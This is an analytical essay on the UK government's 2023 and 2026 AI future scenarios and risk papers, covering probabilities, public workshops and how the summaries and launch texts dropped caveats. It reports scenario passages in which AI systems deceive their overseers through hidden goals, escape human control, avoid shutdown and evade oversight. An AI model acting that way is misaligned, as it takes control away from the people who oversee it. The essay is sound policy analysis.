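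The second is hard to reconcile with Unpredictable Advanced AI. GO-Science did so by assuming that the big companies would quickly copy any open-source breakthrough, so in the scenario they lag by only a few weeks. None of the five scenarios covers a two-year delay, which would lead to a very different world.

GO-Science described the last three trends as "likely", which is a weak word for trends that every scenario assumes. On the yardstick in Annex A, "likely" means a 55–75% chance. Three unrelated events with a 65% chance each would all happen only about 27% of the time. These trends are partly related, and GO-Science probably used the word in its everyday sense, but the trends were still worth testing.

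In Annex C, GO-Science suggested that policymakers test their assumptions by asking what would happen if something they expected to continue, such as the dominance of big technology companies, did not. It also wrote ten "wildcards", two for each critical uncertainty, which it considered possible but not likely by 2030. They include the theft and release of a leading company's models, a movement of people who refuse to use AI, and an AI that improves itself until it exceeds all humans at all cognitive tasks. Researchers in one of the main scenarios fear this last outcome, superintelligence, but it does not happen in any of the five. GO-Science included it as a wildcard because its effects could be so large, but acknowledged that experts disputed whether it was possible by 2030.

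### What 32 members of the public thought

GO-Science also sought views on the scenarios from people outside government and the AI field. The research company Thinks recruited 32 people in three locations, with a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI. Each attended one workshop in person and then another online. In the first, they discussed what they already knew, ranked the importance of safety, capability, use and constraints, and considered summaries of the five scenarios. In the second, they reviewed the main risks and opportunities and discussed who should do what about them.

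| Scenario | How plausible participants found it | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Largely plausible, and some thought it was already starting | Accidents and misuse |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Inevitable, including the backlash, though a few expected only "teething problems" | Job losses and inequality |
| AI "Wild West" | Somewhat plausible if the government regulates badly | Fraud and large-scale misuse |
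| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Mixed, with some finding it quite plausible given the pace of progress | Loss of human autonomy, and AI that bypasses security |
| AI Disappoints | Divided between those who remembered past hype and those who expected society to keep pushing AI forward | Wasted money and effort |

GO-Science acknowledged that it had run the exercise faster and on a smaller scale than it would have liked. It reported participants' opinions without saying how many people held each one, and 32 people would be too few to measure national opinion anyway. The results are more useful as a sign of which stories people found easy to believe. Participants were familiar with job losses, and one mentioned call centres that had already closed. They found an AGI much harder to picture.

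Participants agreed that safety mattered most, and they found risks easier to imagine than benefits. The scenarios probably encouraged this, since GO-Science had designed them to be troubling. The facilitators told participants this and reminded them during the session. But the scenarios can't be the whole explanation, because participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any of them.

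Participants' support for "constraints" is harder to interpret because GO-Science had redefined this factor for the workshops to include stricter regulation and stronger laws as well as limited access to data and computers. Participants treated constraints as a way of making AI safer, which is natural under that definition. Their support doesn't show that they wanted a few large companies to control access to AI, as happens in the scenarios with an access score of 1.

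Participants liked the AI Disappoints scenario best. It has the lowest capability score of the five, and GO-Science had written it as a story of failed promises and wasted investment. One participant found the other scenarios "more gloomy" and said that in this one society and jobs were "still here".

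## Whether the scenarios covered enough and needed probabilities

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) attached no probabilities to its scenarios, so the 32 workshop participants had to judge for themselves how plausible each one was. GO-Science made the same choice in June 2026, writing that estimating the likelihood of its revised scenarios was outside the report's scope. Whether this was wise depends partly on how readers use scenarios without probabilities, and partly on whether the scenarios covered a wide enough range, which events have already partly tested.

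### Reasons for leaving out probabilities

GO-Science's main reason is what it calls "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know the full range of possible outcomes, let alone their probabilities. Insurers can price house fires because they have records of many past fires, but nobody has a similar record for machines that can do most office jobs.

Detailed scenarios are also poorly suited to probabilities. The 2026 scenarios have six factors, each scored from 1 to 5, which allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, so the world is very unlikely to match any one scenario exactly. GO-Science expects the future to mix elements of several scenarios or to move from one to another. In that case, nobody could say which scenario had come true, and giving each of the five a percentage would be falsely precise.

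Officials can also test a plan against the scenarios without knowing how likely each one is. If the plan fails badly in one scenario and a cheap change would fix it, the change may be worth making even if that scenario is improbable. Labelling a scenario "unlikely" might lead busy officials to skip testing their plans against it.

These arguments are stronger for whole scenarios than for the biggest difference between them, the pace of AI progress. GO-Science grouped the 2026 scenarios by whether progress slows, continues at about its current rate or accelerates sharply by 2030. These three possibilities barely overlap and cover nearly everything that could happen, so experts could reasonably give each one a probability. They could avoid false precision by using a band such as 25–35% from the UK intelligence assessment yardstick, which GO-Science had printed in its October 2023 paper on future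 risks.

It also went too far in writing that uncertainty, unlike risk, "cannot be resolved by collecting more data". More data can at least reduce uncertainty. GO-Science revised its scenarios because three years of new evidence had made some of them look dated.

It did address likelihood to some extent. One of its key findings is that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate frontier AI. This implies that Open Frontier, the 2026 scenario in which many companies and countries compete at the frontier, is among the less likely. It also describes the middle group as a continuation of current trends, which encourages readers to treat that group as the default.

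### What budgets need

Suppose a programme costs $c$ now and would save $b$ if AI replaced office workers quickly, but nothing otherwise. On average, it is worth the money if the probability $p$ of rapid replacement is high enough that

$$p > \frac{c}{b}$$

If the programme costs £200 million and would save £2 billion, the threshold is 10%. A department doesn't need an exact value for $p$ to use this rule. An estimate of 25–35% would justify the programme, and an estimate below 5% would rule it out. With an estimate of 5–30%, which falls on both sides of the threshold, officials couldn't decide yet, but they would know which question they most needed to study.

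Without probability estimates, people may simply count scenarios. GO-Science suggested that officials might prioritise actions common to more than one scenario. But in the 2026 set, AI progress slows in two scenarios, continues in two and accelerates in one. Someone who weights them equally gives a slowdown a 40% chance and an acceleration 20%, although those figures reflect only how many scenarios of each kind GO-Science wrote.

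### The argument over climate scenarios

Climate scientists had a very similar dispute in 2001. The year before, the IPCC, the UN's climate research body, had published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. It called them all equally sound and declined to give probabilities. Combined with a range of climate models, the scenarios implied warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, argued that governments needed estimates of how likely different amounts of warming were before they could respond sensibly. He worried that if the experts who built the scenarios gave no odds, people who knew less would invent their own.

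Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying Dangers in an Uncertain Climate* (2001). They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, whereas emissions depend on what societies choose. They thought that each scenario described what would follow from certain choices, and that experts' guesses about those choices would hide the uncertainty by suggesting a consensus that didn't exist.

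Schneider's worry soon proved justified. In *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*, published that July, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% interval for warming of 1.7 to 4.9°C. They stated this assumption, but the IPCC had never said that the scenarios were equally likely. Later users made a worse mistake. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that many researchers had presented a newer, very high emissions pathway as the expected outcome, when its developers had meant it as an extreme case.

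Grübler and Nakicenovic still had a good point that probabilities depend on people's choices. If a government publishes a 60% chance of mass unemployment and then acts to prevent it, its response changes the probability. For AI, this objection applies most to outcomes that British policy can change, such as how public services use AI or how workers retrain. It applies less to the pace of progress at the leading American and Chinese companies. The Government Office for Science acknowledged in Annex C that British policymakers could only partly influence global factors such as AI capability.

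Schneider's later work offers a compromise. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005), in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, estimated the chance that each of several possible paths for greenhouse gas concentrations would lead to dangerous warming, and left the choice of path to governments. GO-Science could similarly ask experts how likely a major AI-enabled cyberattack would be if progress continued and open models stayed close to the frontier. The answer would be useful even to readers unwilling to guess how fast AI will progress.

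### How scenarios affect judgement

Psychologists have found that a story can seem more probable than one of its own parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The combination can't be more probable than the suspension, because it includes the suspension. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the suspension easier to believe.

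Each of GO-Science's 2023 scenarios includes a list of turning points in 2025 that explains how the world got to 2030. These causal details make the scenarios easier to use in a workshop, but they probably also make them seem more likely than they are.

Considering several scenarios doesn't reliably correct this. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported exercises in which experts worked through alternative futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. The experts found so many of the stories persuasive that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%. The effect was greater among flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters.

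Other experiments are more favourable. Paul Schoemaker found in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) that business students gave ranges about 50% wider after building scenarios. That is usually an improvement, since people's ranges tend to be too narrow. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2015) that using a single scenario raised or lowered transport planners' opinion of an investment depending on how well it suited that scenario. Using several scenarios didn't change the planners' overall confidence, but it increased their preference for flexible investments.

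So scenarios seem to help people prepare for more than one future, but they distort people's sense of how likely each future is. None of these four studies compared scenarios with and without stated probabilities, which was the choice GO-Science faced. Stated probabilities might correct readers' guesses, or readers might rely on them too much.

### The 2023 scenarios and what happened

The turning points in Annex C are the easiest part of the 2023 scenarios to check. GO-Science didn't predict that any of them would happen, and the five scenarios' turning points could not all have happened together. The table lists one important turning point from each scenario.

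| Scenario | Turning point in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Conflict disrupts the supply of advanced chips | Chips were scarce at times, but no such disruption occurred |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | A shortage of data centres pushes developers towards narrow AI | Companies planned a vast building programme and kept improving general models |
| AI "Wild West" | Authoritarian states' cheap, capable AI products spread worldwide | Largely happened, with Chinese models such as DeepSeek's |
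| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | A breakthrough in model design restores confidence in rapid progress | Roughly happened, through training models to reason step by step, which began in 2024 |
| AI Disappoints | Investors pull out after errors delay major products | The opposite happened, as outside funding for AI companies more than tripled |

The two rough successes come from very different scenarios. In reality, a few companies with closed models have made rapid progress, and cheap open models have followed close behind. According to GO-Science, an open model now typically matches a leading closed one about three months after the closed model's release. None of the 2023 scenarios included both developments, because access in each was either tightly controlled or very open.

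In AI Disappoints, the low-end scenario, AI systems in 2030 still have trouble with multi-step tasks such as complex reasoning and usually need close human supervision. In reality, by late 2026, leading models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has found proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. The scenario also has AI struggling with high-quality video in 2030, but OpenAI previewed Sora, which generates realistic short videos from text, in February 2024, a month after the date on the cover of Annex C.

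In 2026, AI can therefore already do more than the scenario described for 2030. A financial crash could still happen, but it would not remove abilities that models already have. The scenario's description of how businesses use AI has so far proved much more accurate. GO-Science reported in 2026 that only about one in four UK firms used AI, and that fewer than a third of employees at those firms did so. Old data systems and a lack of skills, which hold companies back in AI Disappoints, remain plausible reasons for slow adoption.

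At the high end of the scenarios, the apparent AGI in Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge can work on one task for days or weeks. Models have already partly reached this in software, where METR's measure stood at 12 hours in February 2026. But the system in the scenario can do almost any task and control robots, while current models' abilities are much more uneven. In 2026, GO-Science still listed reliability and continual learning from experience as unsolved problems.

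AI has not yet exceeded the top of the 2023 range, and the experts who told GO-Science that a system beyond that range was implausible by 2030 may still be right. But their view looks much weaker than it did, particularly since November 2026, when the AI Futures Project brought its forecast for superhuman AI researchers forward to 2027.

### The 2026 revision

GO-Science kept its method for the new set but rewrote the evidence and all the stories. In 2023, it had treated AI's effect on jobs as part of how widely people used AI. In 2026, it made labour displacement a separate, sixth critical uncertainty, so that a scenario could have heavy use of AI without heavy job losses. A displacement score of 1 means AI mainly helps workers, and 5 means it mainly replaces them.

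| Factor | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Access | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Security | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Progress slows after 2028 in the first two scenarios, and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In **Slow Burn**, the successor to AI Disappoints, shortages of computing power and specialised data hold developers back, and a market correction in 2028 briefly slows economic growth. Legal limits and public opposition keep most AI systems tightly restricted. In **Open Frontier**, which replaces AI "Wild West", conflict restricts the supply of computing power. Cheap open models spread widely and help both new businesses and attackers.

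In the next two scenarios, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and could automate most remote jobs. **Augmented Growth** is new and is the most hopeful scenario in either set. People stay involved in most work, unemployment is stable and wages rise. In **Transformation Economy**, based on AI Disrupts the Workforce, companies replace staff on a large scale from 2029. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes to American AI companies. The resulting fall in consumer spending cancels nearly all the growth Britain might have expected from AI.

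The Take-Off scenario combines "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" with parts of "Unpredictable Advanced AI". From 2029, automated research makes AI improve very quickly, until it outperforms experts at almost all cognitive tasks. The leading system has learned hidden goals during training and deceives the people who check it. Meanwhile, the United States and China race each other and neglect safety.

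The new set of scenarios fixes some faults in the old one. It includes a cooperative world, and access scores are no longer all 1 or 5. Two of the scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have equally capable AI but very different results for workers, although several other factors differ between them.

Augmented Growth is hard to reconcile with the rule that scenarios leave out new action by the UK government. In it, the EU agrees shared safety standards with the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British ministers presumably helped to negotiate those standards.

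The revision also lost a useful combination of high capability and low use. Unpredictable Advanced AI scored 5 for capability and only 2 for use, whereas every scenario in the new set that scores 3 or more for capability scores 4 or 5 for adoption. GO-Science acknowledged that highly capable AI could coexist with low adoption, especially if access is restricted or organisations struggle to change, but it didn't write a scenario about this. That is a serious gap, because very capable models and patchy business use are a fair description of 2026. The new set also has no scenario in which the most powerful models are freely available.

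### Was the 2023 range too low?

The scores can't answer this, because GO-Science redefined the scale. In 2023, a capability score of 1 meant systems that mostly responded to requests under human supervision. In 2026 it means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". An annex comparing the two sets says that GO-Science lowered the capability score from 3 in AI "Wild West" to 1 in Open Frontier to represent a slowdown. But the AI in Open Frontier is far more powerful. It can run cyberattack campaigns lasting weeks, and some systems escape human control, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In AI "Wild West", the main dangers were cloned voices and large-scale fraud. (The annex also gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, whereas the scenario itself has a 3.)

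The descriptions show a clear move upwards:

| Part of the range | 2023 scenarios | 2026 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | Systems that have trouble with multi-step tasks | Agents that automate many digital jobs but struggle with open-ended ones |
| Middle | Better generative AI and strong narrow systems | AI that matches most people at most cognitive tasks |
| High end | An initial AGI | AI that outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

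The most striking change is in the middle of the range. GO-Science has kept its definition of AGI. In 2023, AGI was at the top of the range, but the AI in the middle trajectory, where progress simply continues, now appears to meet that definition. At the high end, rapid self-improvement has moved from a wildcard into one of the five main scenarios.

GO-Science can fairly reply that scenarios should work this way. It warned that the first set might soon be out of date, included a low scenario to test plans that relied on AI, and replaced the set when the evidence changed. It also made a good decision in 2023 to include an AGI scenario despite experts' doubts.

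Even so, the low end was too low. AI Disappoints was a scenario for 2030, but by 2026 it was no longer possible, at least as a description of technology. All three parts of the range also moved up. If the original range had been well centred, new evidence would more likely have ruled out something at the top as well as at the bottom. A single revision is weak evidence of bias, but expert surveys and Epoch AI's projection of training compute also turned out too cautious.

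Without probabilities, readers can't judge how large the mistake was. If GO-Science had given AI Disappoints a 10% chance, the fact that it didn't happen would not reflect badly on the forecast, but at 40% it would suggest that GO-Science's experts had seriously underestimated AI.

The new low end may soon be out of date too. In GO-Science's capability annex, AI in the slowest trajectory completes technical tasks that take an experienced person days, and in the middle trajectory, tasks that take a month or longer. The METR figure for February 2026 was already a day and a half of work. GO-Science cited a doubling time of about seven months for task length across many fields, although the METR figures in its introduction imply about three. Even at seven months, task length would pass a working month in the spring of 2028. This suggests that the slowest trajectory requires progress to slow down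 soon, though passing a working month would not show that AI could do most remote jobs.

### How departments have used the scenarios

There is little public evidence of how the scenarios affected policy. GO-Science wrote that departments had widely used the 2023 scenarios to test policies and that the scenarios were "in regular demand", but it gave no figures and named no policy that had changed as a result. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes the exercises that GO-Science recommends but gives no examples of their results.

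The 2026 report includes one case study, from the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the new scenarios to look for weaknesses in its strategies. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector to check whether its versions were credible, and used their answers to refine them. The case study describes this method in some detail but not what the department learned or did next.

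The department's use of the scenarios also shows how readers supply their own odds. It assumed highly capable AI as a baseline and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It reasoned that the important question for health care was how Britain would deploy and govern advanced AI, rather than whether such AI would exist. That may be a sound judgement, but it gives the two slower scenarios no weight. All three scenarios it used have adoption scores of 4 or 5, so none describes highly capable AI that hospitals are slow to adopt.

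## Where the papers' summaries are firmer than their text

Few ministers or officials have time to read a long technical paper in full, so its summaries matter a lot. The discussion paper has no executive summary, but each main section opens with a few summary sentences, and the paper ends with a one-page conclusion. Annexes A and B each open with a summary. Several of these passages are firmer than the text they summarise, and a few are softer.

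The summaries omit three kinds of caveat, and each omission misleads readers in a different way. A condition limits a claim to cases where something else is also true. A gap in the evidence means nobody has yet done the research that would settle the question. A disagreement means informed people draw different conclusions from much the same evidence.

### Dropped conditions

One heading in the discussion paper reads "Rapid AI progress is likely to continue for several years". The conclusion omits "likely" and reads "Systematic trends driving recent growth will continue for the next several years." But in the body of the paper, DSIT wrote that it was "uncertain how long this trend will continue".

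These sentences are about different trends, so they don't flatly contradict each other. The uncertain trend is the fall in models' error at next-word prediction as compute and data grow. The "systematic trends" are the growth in compute and data and the improvement of algorithms. A subheading in the original PDF of the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) makes this clear, but the web edition doesn't have it, so online readers have to work out which trends the conclusion means.

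But growth in compute and data depends on the uncertain trend of larger models performing better. According to DSIT, that trend was the main reason developers used more of both. If it stopped, investors would have much less reason to pay for the next tenfold increase. The conclusion therefore needed a condition, such as "as long as larger models keep performing better". The trends did continue, but that doesn't justify the wording, because a forecaster who writes "will" whenever the chance is 70% will also be right most of the time.

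In the body of Annex A, the UK Government Office for Science called AI improvement "almost certain" provided that developers kept the inputs they needed. In Annex C, it wrote once that improvement "looks certain" and once that it was "almost certain", both times without that condition.

The change is smaller than it looks, because only "some level of capability improvement" looked certain, and only for a next generation of models that companies already expected to train with about ten times as much compute. Two paragraphs later, GO-Science mentioned possible shortages of compute and data. Someone who saw only the one sentence would miss most of this doubt.

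Leaving out a condition is fair if the writer lowers the probability to match. If $I$ is improvement and $C$ is the condition that the inputs remain available, then

$$P(I) = P(I \mid C)\,P(C) + P(I \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)$$

Suppose improvement has a 97% chance if the inputs remain available and a 50% chance if they don't. The overall chance reaches 95%, the bottom of the "almost certain" band, only if the chance of the inputs remaining available is at least about 96%. If that chance is 50%, the overall chance is about 74%, which is in the "likely" band.

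Annex A's summary is firmer than its body in stating, without any condition, that models were "likely" to become more capable in the short term. The same sentence is softer than the body on who would build them. In the body, GO-Science considered it "highly likely" that a select few companies would develop frontier models in the near future, but in the summary this was only "likely".

### Dropped gaps in the evidence

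DSIT opened its section on future capabilities by attributing AI progress to "predictable improvements" in model performance. In the body, it limited this predictability to next-word prediction and average test scores, and wrote that performance on specific real-world problems was "much harder to predict".

In the section summary, DSIT mentioned surprises only as an addition, writing that unexpected new capabilities "may also emerge". A reader who stopped there could easily think that developers largely know what their next model will be able to do. DSIT corrected that impression in the conclusion, where it wrote, "We cannot predict which specific capabilities will emerge as AI improves".

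The summary of current capabilities is one-sided in a different way. DSIT wrote that these capabilities "may be greater than we have been able to assess" and had appeared faster than expected. The body supports both statements but also includes contrary evidence. Models did worse when researchers reworded questions to differ from the training data, which suggests that some test scores overstated what the models could do. Progress had also fallen short of expert predictions in some areas. In Annex A, GO-Science added that test questions might have entered the training data unnoticed, which would inflate scores.

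Tests could overestimate or underestimate AI's capabilities, but DSIT's summary warned only that they might underestimate them. The summary did mention that models had major problems with factual accuracy and reliability. The conclusion mentioned neither problem.

The most important omission concerns biological and chemical weapons. DSIT wrote in its summary of the section on misuse that frontier AI "may help bad actors" to design them. The summary left out the caveat, given in the body, that it was unclear whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies "do not yet control for this".

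A study can show that a chatbot gives people dangerous information without showing that it makes them more dangerous. To measure the added risk, researchers need to compare people who have both the chatbot and a search engine with people who have only the search engine. According to DSIT, researchers had not yet measured the difference between these groups, so it could have been large or close to zero.

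The word "may" rightly signals doubt but doesn't explain why the claim is doubtful. Readers can't tell whether researchers had tested it many times with mixed results or nobody had tested it properly. DSIT also left two other points from the body out of this summary: experts disagreed about how much AI advances would add to biological risks, and significant barriers remained for novel laboratory work.

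In the next sentence of the same summary, DSIT wrote that frontier AI would "almost certainly" continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers. It took this judgement from Annex B, in which the UK government also wrote that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly remain an impediment" to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks. The summaries of both papers include the warning but omit the impediment, which makes the imbalance worse.

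Annex B's summary also states the warning more strongly than its body does. According to the body, generative AI lowers the barriers for people who want to carry out attacks previously beyond them. According to the summary, it "will almost certainly enable" them to do so. Lower barriers could still keep nearly everyone out, but the summary's claim is true only if some attackers succeed. The summary also omits the government's doubt about whether larger language models would lead to much better practical applications by 2025.

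The omission of the web search problem is odd because DSIT wrote the discussion paper to argue for more research. The missing comparison clearly needed research, and an official who knew about it could have commissioned an experiment. The government soon had a suitable body to run one, the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates its first evaluations of frontier AI to November 2023.

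### Disagreements that survived

The summaries are most careful about the most dramatic claims. DSIT wrote in its summary of the risk of losing control of AI that the concern "is contested", just as it called the risk "controversial" and "hotly disputed" in the body. In the conclusion, it reported that some people thought loss of control very unlikely, or thought general AI agents would be easy to control. It also included the views that there was little evidence of such agents arriving soon and that current capabilities were not heading towards fully general AI.

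The apparent size of each group sometimes changed, however:

| Group | In the body | In the summary or conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who doubt that human-level AI will come soon | "Many, if not most" | "Some" (conclusion) |
| People who think loss of control is very unlikely | "Many experts" | "Some" (conclusion) |
| People who are worried about loss of control | "Many experts" | "Some experts" (section summary) |
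| Annex A: people who think an existential threat is very unlikely | "Many experts" | "Many experts" (summary) |

"Many" became "some" for both the worried and the sceptical experts, so this doesn't look like an attempt to favour one side. The change in the first row matters most, because it turned a possible majority into a group of unknown size. "Some" was arguably the safer word, since DSIT cited weak evidence for "most", but in that case DSIT should have used it in the body too.

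DSIT reported one disagreement in the body of the discussion paper but left it out of the section summary and the conclusion. Some critics accepted that future AI might be dangerous but thought that discussing this drew attention away from present harms. Similarly, in the body of the UK government's Annex A, GO-Science wrote that tackling today's risks would be good preparation for some future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient", but it included only the first point in the summary. The omitted point was relevant to the summit, where ministers had made bias a secondary topic.

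GO-Science left out a smaller qualification when it wrote in the summary that open-source models "will almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". In the body, it described only the improvement as almost certain. That these models would stay behind was "the balance of opinion" among the experts it consulted, so some of them presumably disagreed.

The summaries probably reported disagreements better than gaps in the evidence because the disagreements had people to defend them. Bengio and Narayanan both reviewed the discussion paper, and either could have objected if the conclusion had left out his side of the argument. Nobody had a similar stake in making sure it mentioned gaps in the evidence, such as a missing control group.

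### Phrases that shift the burden of proof

In both the summary and the body of Annex A, GO-Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI. It would have been equally true to write that there was insufficient evidence to establish such a threat. GO-Science's wording suggests that the sceptics are the ones who have to prove their case.

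The phrase also doesn't indicate how likely an event is, because nobody can rule out an event with a one-in-three chance or a one-in-a-million chance. GO-Science said the risk couldn't be ruled out because AI's development is uncertain, but for the same reason nobody can rule out that the risk is negligible.

Putting the burden of proof on people is reasonable when they can meet it. Medicines regulators make companies show that a new drug is safe enough to sell, because the companies have the data and can run the trials. A government could ask something similar of a company that wants to release a particular AI model, especially as outsiders usually can't inspect the model. But nobody can show that all future frontier models will be safe, since most of them don't exist yet. Sceptics in 2023 could have produced almost no evidence that would have made GO-Science's sentence false.

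Fortunately, GO-Science didn't rely on this sentence alone. It immediately added that many experts thought the threat very unlikely. It also described three ways in which a catastrophe might happen:

- A self-improving system pursues its goals in a harmful way and avoids being switched off.
- One company's model comes to control several critical systems, which then fail.
- People gradually become dependent on systems they don't understand.

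GO-Science then listed abilities that would make these outcomes more likely, such as evading human oversight or behaving differently in training and in use. Researchers can look for these abilities in real models, so the list is a much better argument for taking the threat seriously than the fact that no one can rule it out.

The other phrase is in the conclusion of the discussion paper. After reporting that some people thought loss of control very unlikely, the UK government wrote that "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research". Taken literally, this can't be right, because a risk with a negligible probability isn't worth a research programme. But the likelihood doesn't have to be very high. The earlier comparison of a programme's cost with its possible savings works here too, except that research costing $r$ has only a chance $q$ of preventing a disaster that would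 cost $L$. If the disaster has probability $p$ without the research, the research is worth the money on average when

$$p > \frac{r}{qL}$$

If the research costs £10 million, the disaster would cost £1 trillion and $q$ is 1%, the threshold is 0.1%. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 2% and someone who thinks it is 40% should both support the research, so their disagreement doesn't affect this decision. Uncertainty about the likelihood is also a poor objection to the research, because it could help to estimate that likelihood.

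The same reasoning doesn't extend to expensive measures. Suppose a strict law would cost £100 billion and have a 50% chance of preventing the disaster. The threshold is then 20%, so the same two people should disagree about the law. DSIT used the phrase only about research, where it is defensible as shorthand, but a minister would be wrong to use it to justify the law.

If the disaster is human extinction, the loss $L$ could be so large that even very expensive measures seem worthwhile at a probability of one in a billion. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, and the same argument would justify equally expensive precautions against countless other imaginable disasters. A government can't pay for them all, so it needs at least a rough idea of which disasters are more likely.

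The Government Office for Science avoided this problem with superintelligence, one of its wildcards in Annex C. It suggested only that policymakers might test their plans against it, which takes little enough effort to be worthwhile even if superintelligence is very unlikely.

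## Which caveats reached the launch, the summit texts and the press

Most people who heard about the papers never read them. They relied on the government's press release, Rishi Sunak's speech at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, the texts from the summit a week later, or the news.

This section follows eight of the papers' caveats through these texts. Earlier sections covered seven of them, and the eighth is about cyber-attacks. In the discussion paper, the UK government wrote that it was uncertain whether frontier AI would help attackers or defenders more. It thought AI was highly likely to help defenders notice unusual activity and scan for weaknesses. But it warned that defence might lag behind attack in the short term, because finding and repairing flaws might require much more capable AI than existed at the time.

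### Eight caveats in five official texts

The first two texts are the press release and Sunak's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). The UK government published the rest at the summit or just after it. 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) is the UK's own account of the event. Two sets of short notes, both titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), count as one text in the table. One set covers the eight roundtables of 1 November, and the other covers 2 November.

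"Kept" means that a reader would learn the point. "Weakened" means that the text has only a vaguer or partial version of it.

| Caveat | Press release | Speech | Declaration | Chair's summary | Roundtable notes | Telling words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not government policy | Absent | Absent | Not applicable | Absent | Kept, about the notes themselves | "our analysis" (speech) |
| Specific abilities can't be predicted | Absent | Weakened | Kept | Weakened | Kept | "hard to predict" (Declaration) |
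| Progress depends on inputs | Absent | Absent | Weakened | Absent | Weakened | "will only increase" (Chair's summary) |
| Many experts think existential risk very unlikely | Weakened | Kept | Absent | Absent | Weakened | "some experts think it will never happen at all" (speech) |
| Added help for biological misuse is unproven | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Weakened | "slightly easier" (roundtable notes) |
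| Balance of cyber attack and defence is unclear | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | "increasing the effectiveness of attacks" (press release) |
| Forecasters have commercial interests | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | "the biggest developers of this technology themselves warn" (speech) |
| Scenarios are not predictions, and benign ones were left out | Weakened | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | "a range of potential scenarios" (press release) |

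Only four of the 40 cells contain "kept", but that makes the texts look worse than they are. A speech has room for few qualifications, and the Declaration was an agreement between governments, not a summary of British research. Omitting a caveat also does little harm unless the text makes the claim that the caveat limits. For example, the Declaration doesn't mention extinction, so reporting how unlikely many experts thought it was would have been less necessary.

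Some ratings are close calls. For example, a more generous reader could count "discussion paper" in the press release as a hint that the papers weren't policy. The table also can't show why anyone omitted a caveat. A speechwriter might have skipped one to save time, to make a stronger impression or because nobody had pointed it out.

### The press release and the speech

In its press release, the UK government wrote that experts and others held "a range of views" about the risks. That is true, but the phrase doesn't specify whether they disagreed about how large the risks were, when they might arrive or whether some existed at all.

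The press release is also the only one of the five texts to mention the scenarios, in a single clause about Annex A. The clause doesn't give their number, describe any of them or explain that GO-Science had excluded benign futures. Sunak did not mention them in his speech. In one of the roundtable notes, "these scenarios" refers to cases in which people lose control of AI, not the five futures for 2030.

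The launch left out the disclaimer that the papers were not government policy, which made them seem more authoritative. The disclaimer appears in the discussion paper, in Annex A and on the UK government's publication page. The press release, however, says that the government "officially publishes" the report, and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that the UK was the first country to "formally summarise the risks". Sunak called the papers "our analysis". None of this is false, because a government can publish an analysis without adopting it as policy, but a listener would reasonably have assumed that ministers endorsed the contents.

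Sunak was most careful when he talked about extinction. He said that loss of control might happen "in the most unlikely but extreme cases". He quoted a statement by AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, then said this was "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now". He also said that there was a real debate, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

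Sunak's wording arguably stated the sceptics' view more strongly than Annex A, where GO-Science had written that many experts saw an existential threat as "highly unlikely". He changed "many" to "some" and "highly unlikely" to "never". He had some basis for "never", since DSIT had reported in the discussion paper that some experts doubted highly capable general-purpose agents would ever be possible.

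Sunak was less careful about biological and chemical weapons. He said the papers gave "a stark warning" that AI could make such weapons easier to build. He hedged with "could" but didn't mention the missing comparison with web search. The discussion paper's summary doesn't mention it either, so a speechwriter who worked from the summary would not have seen the problem.

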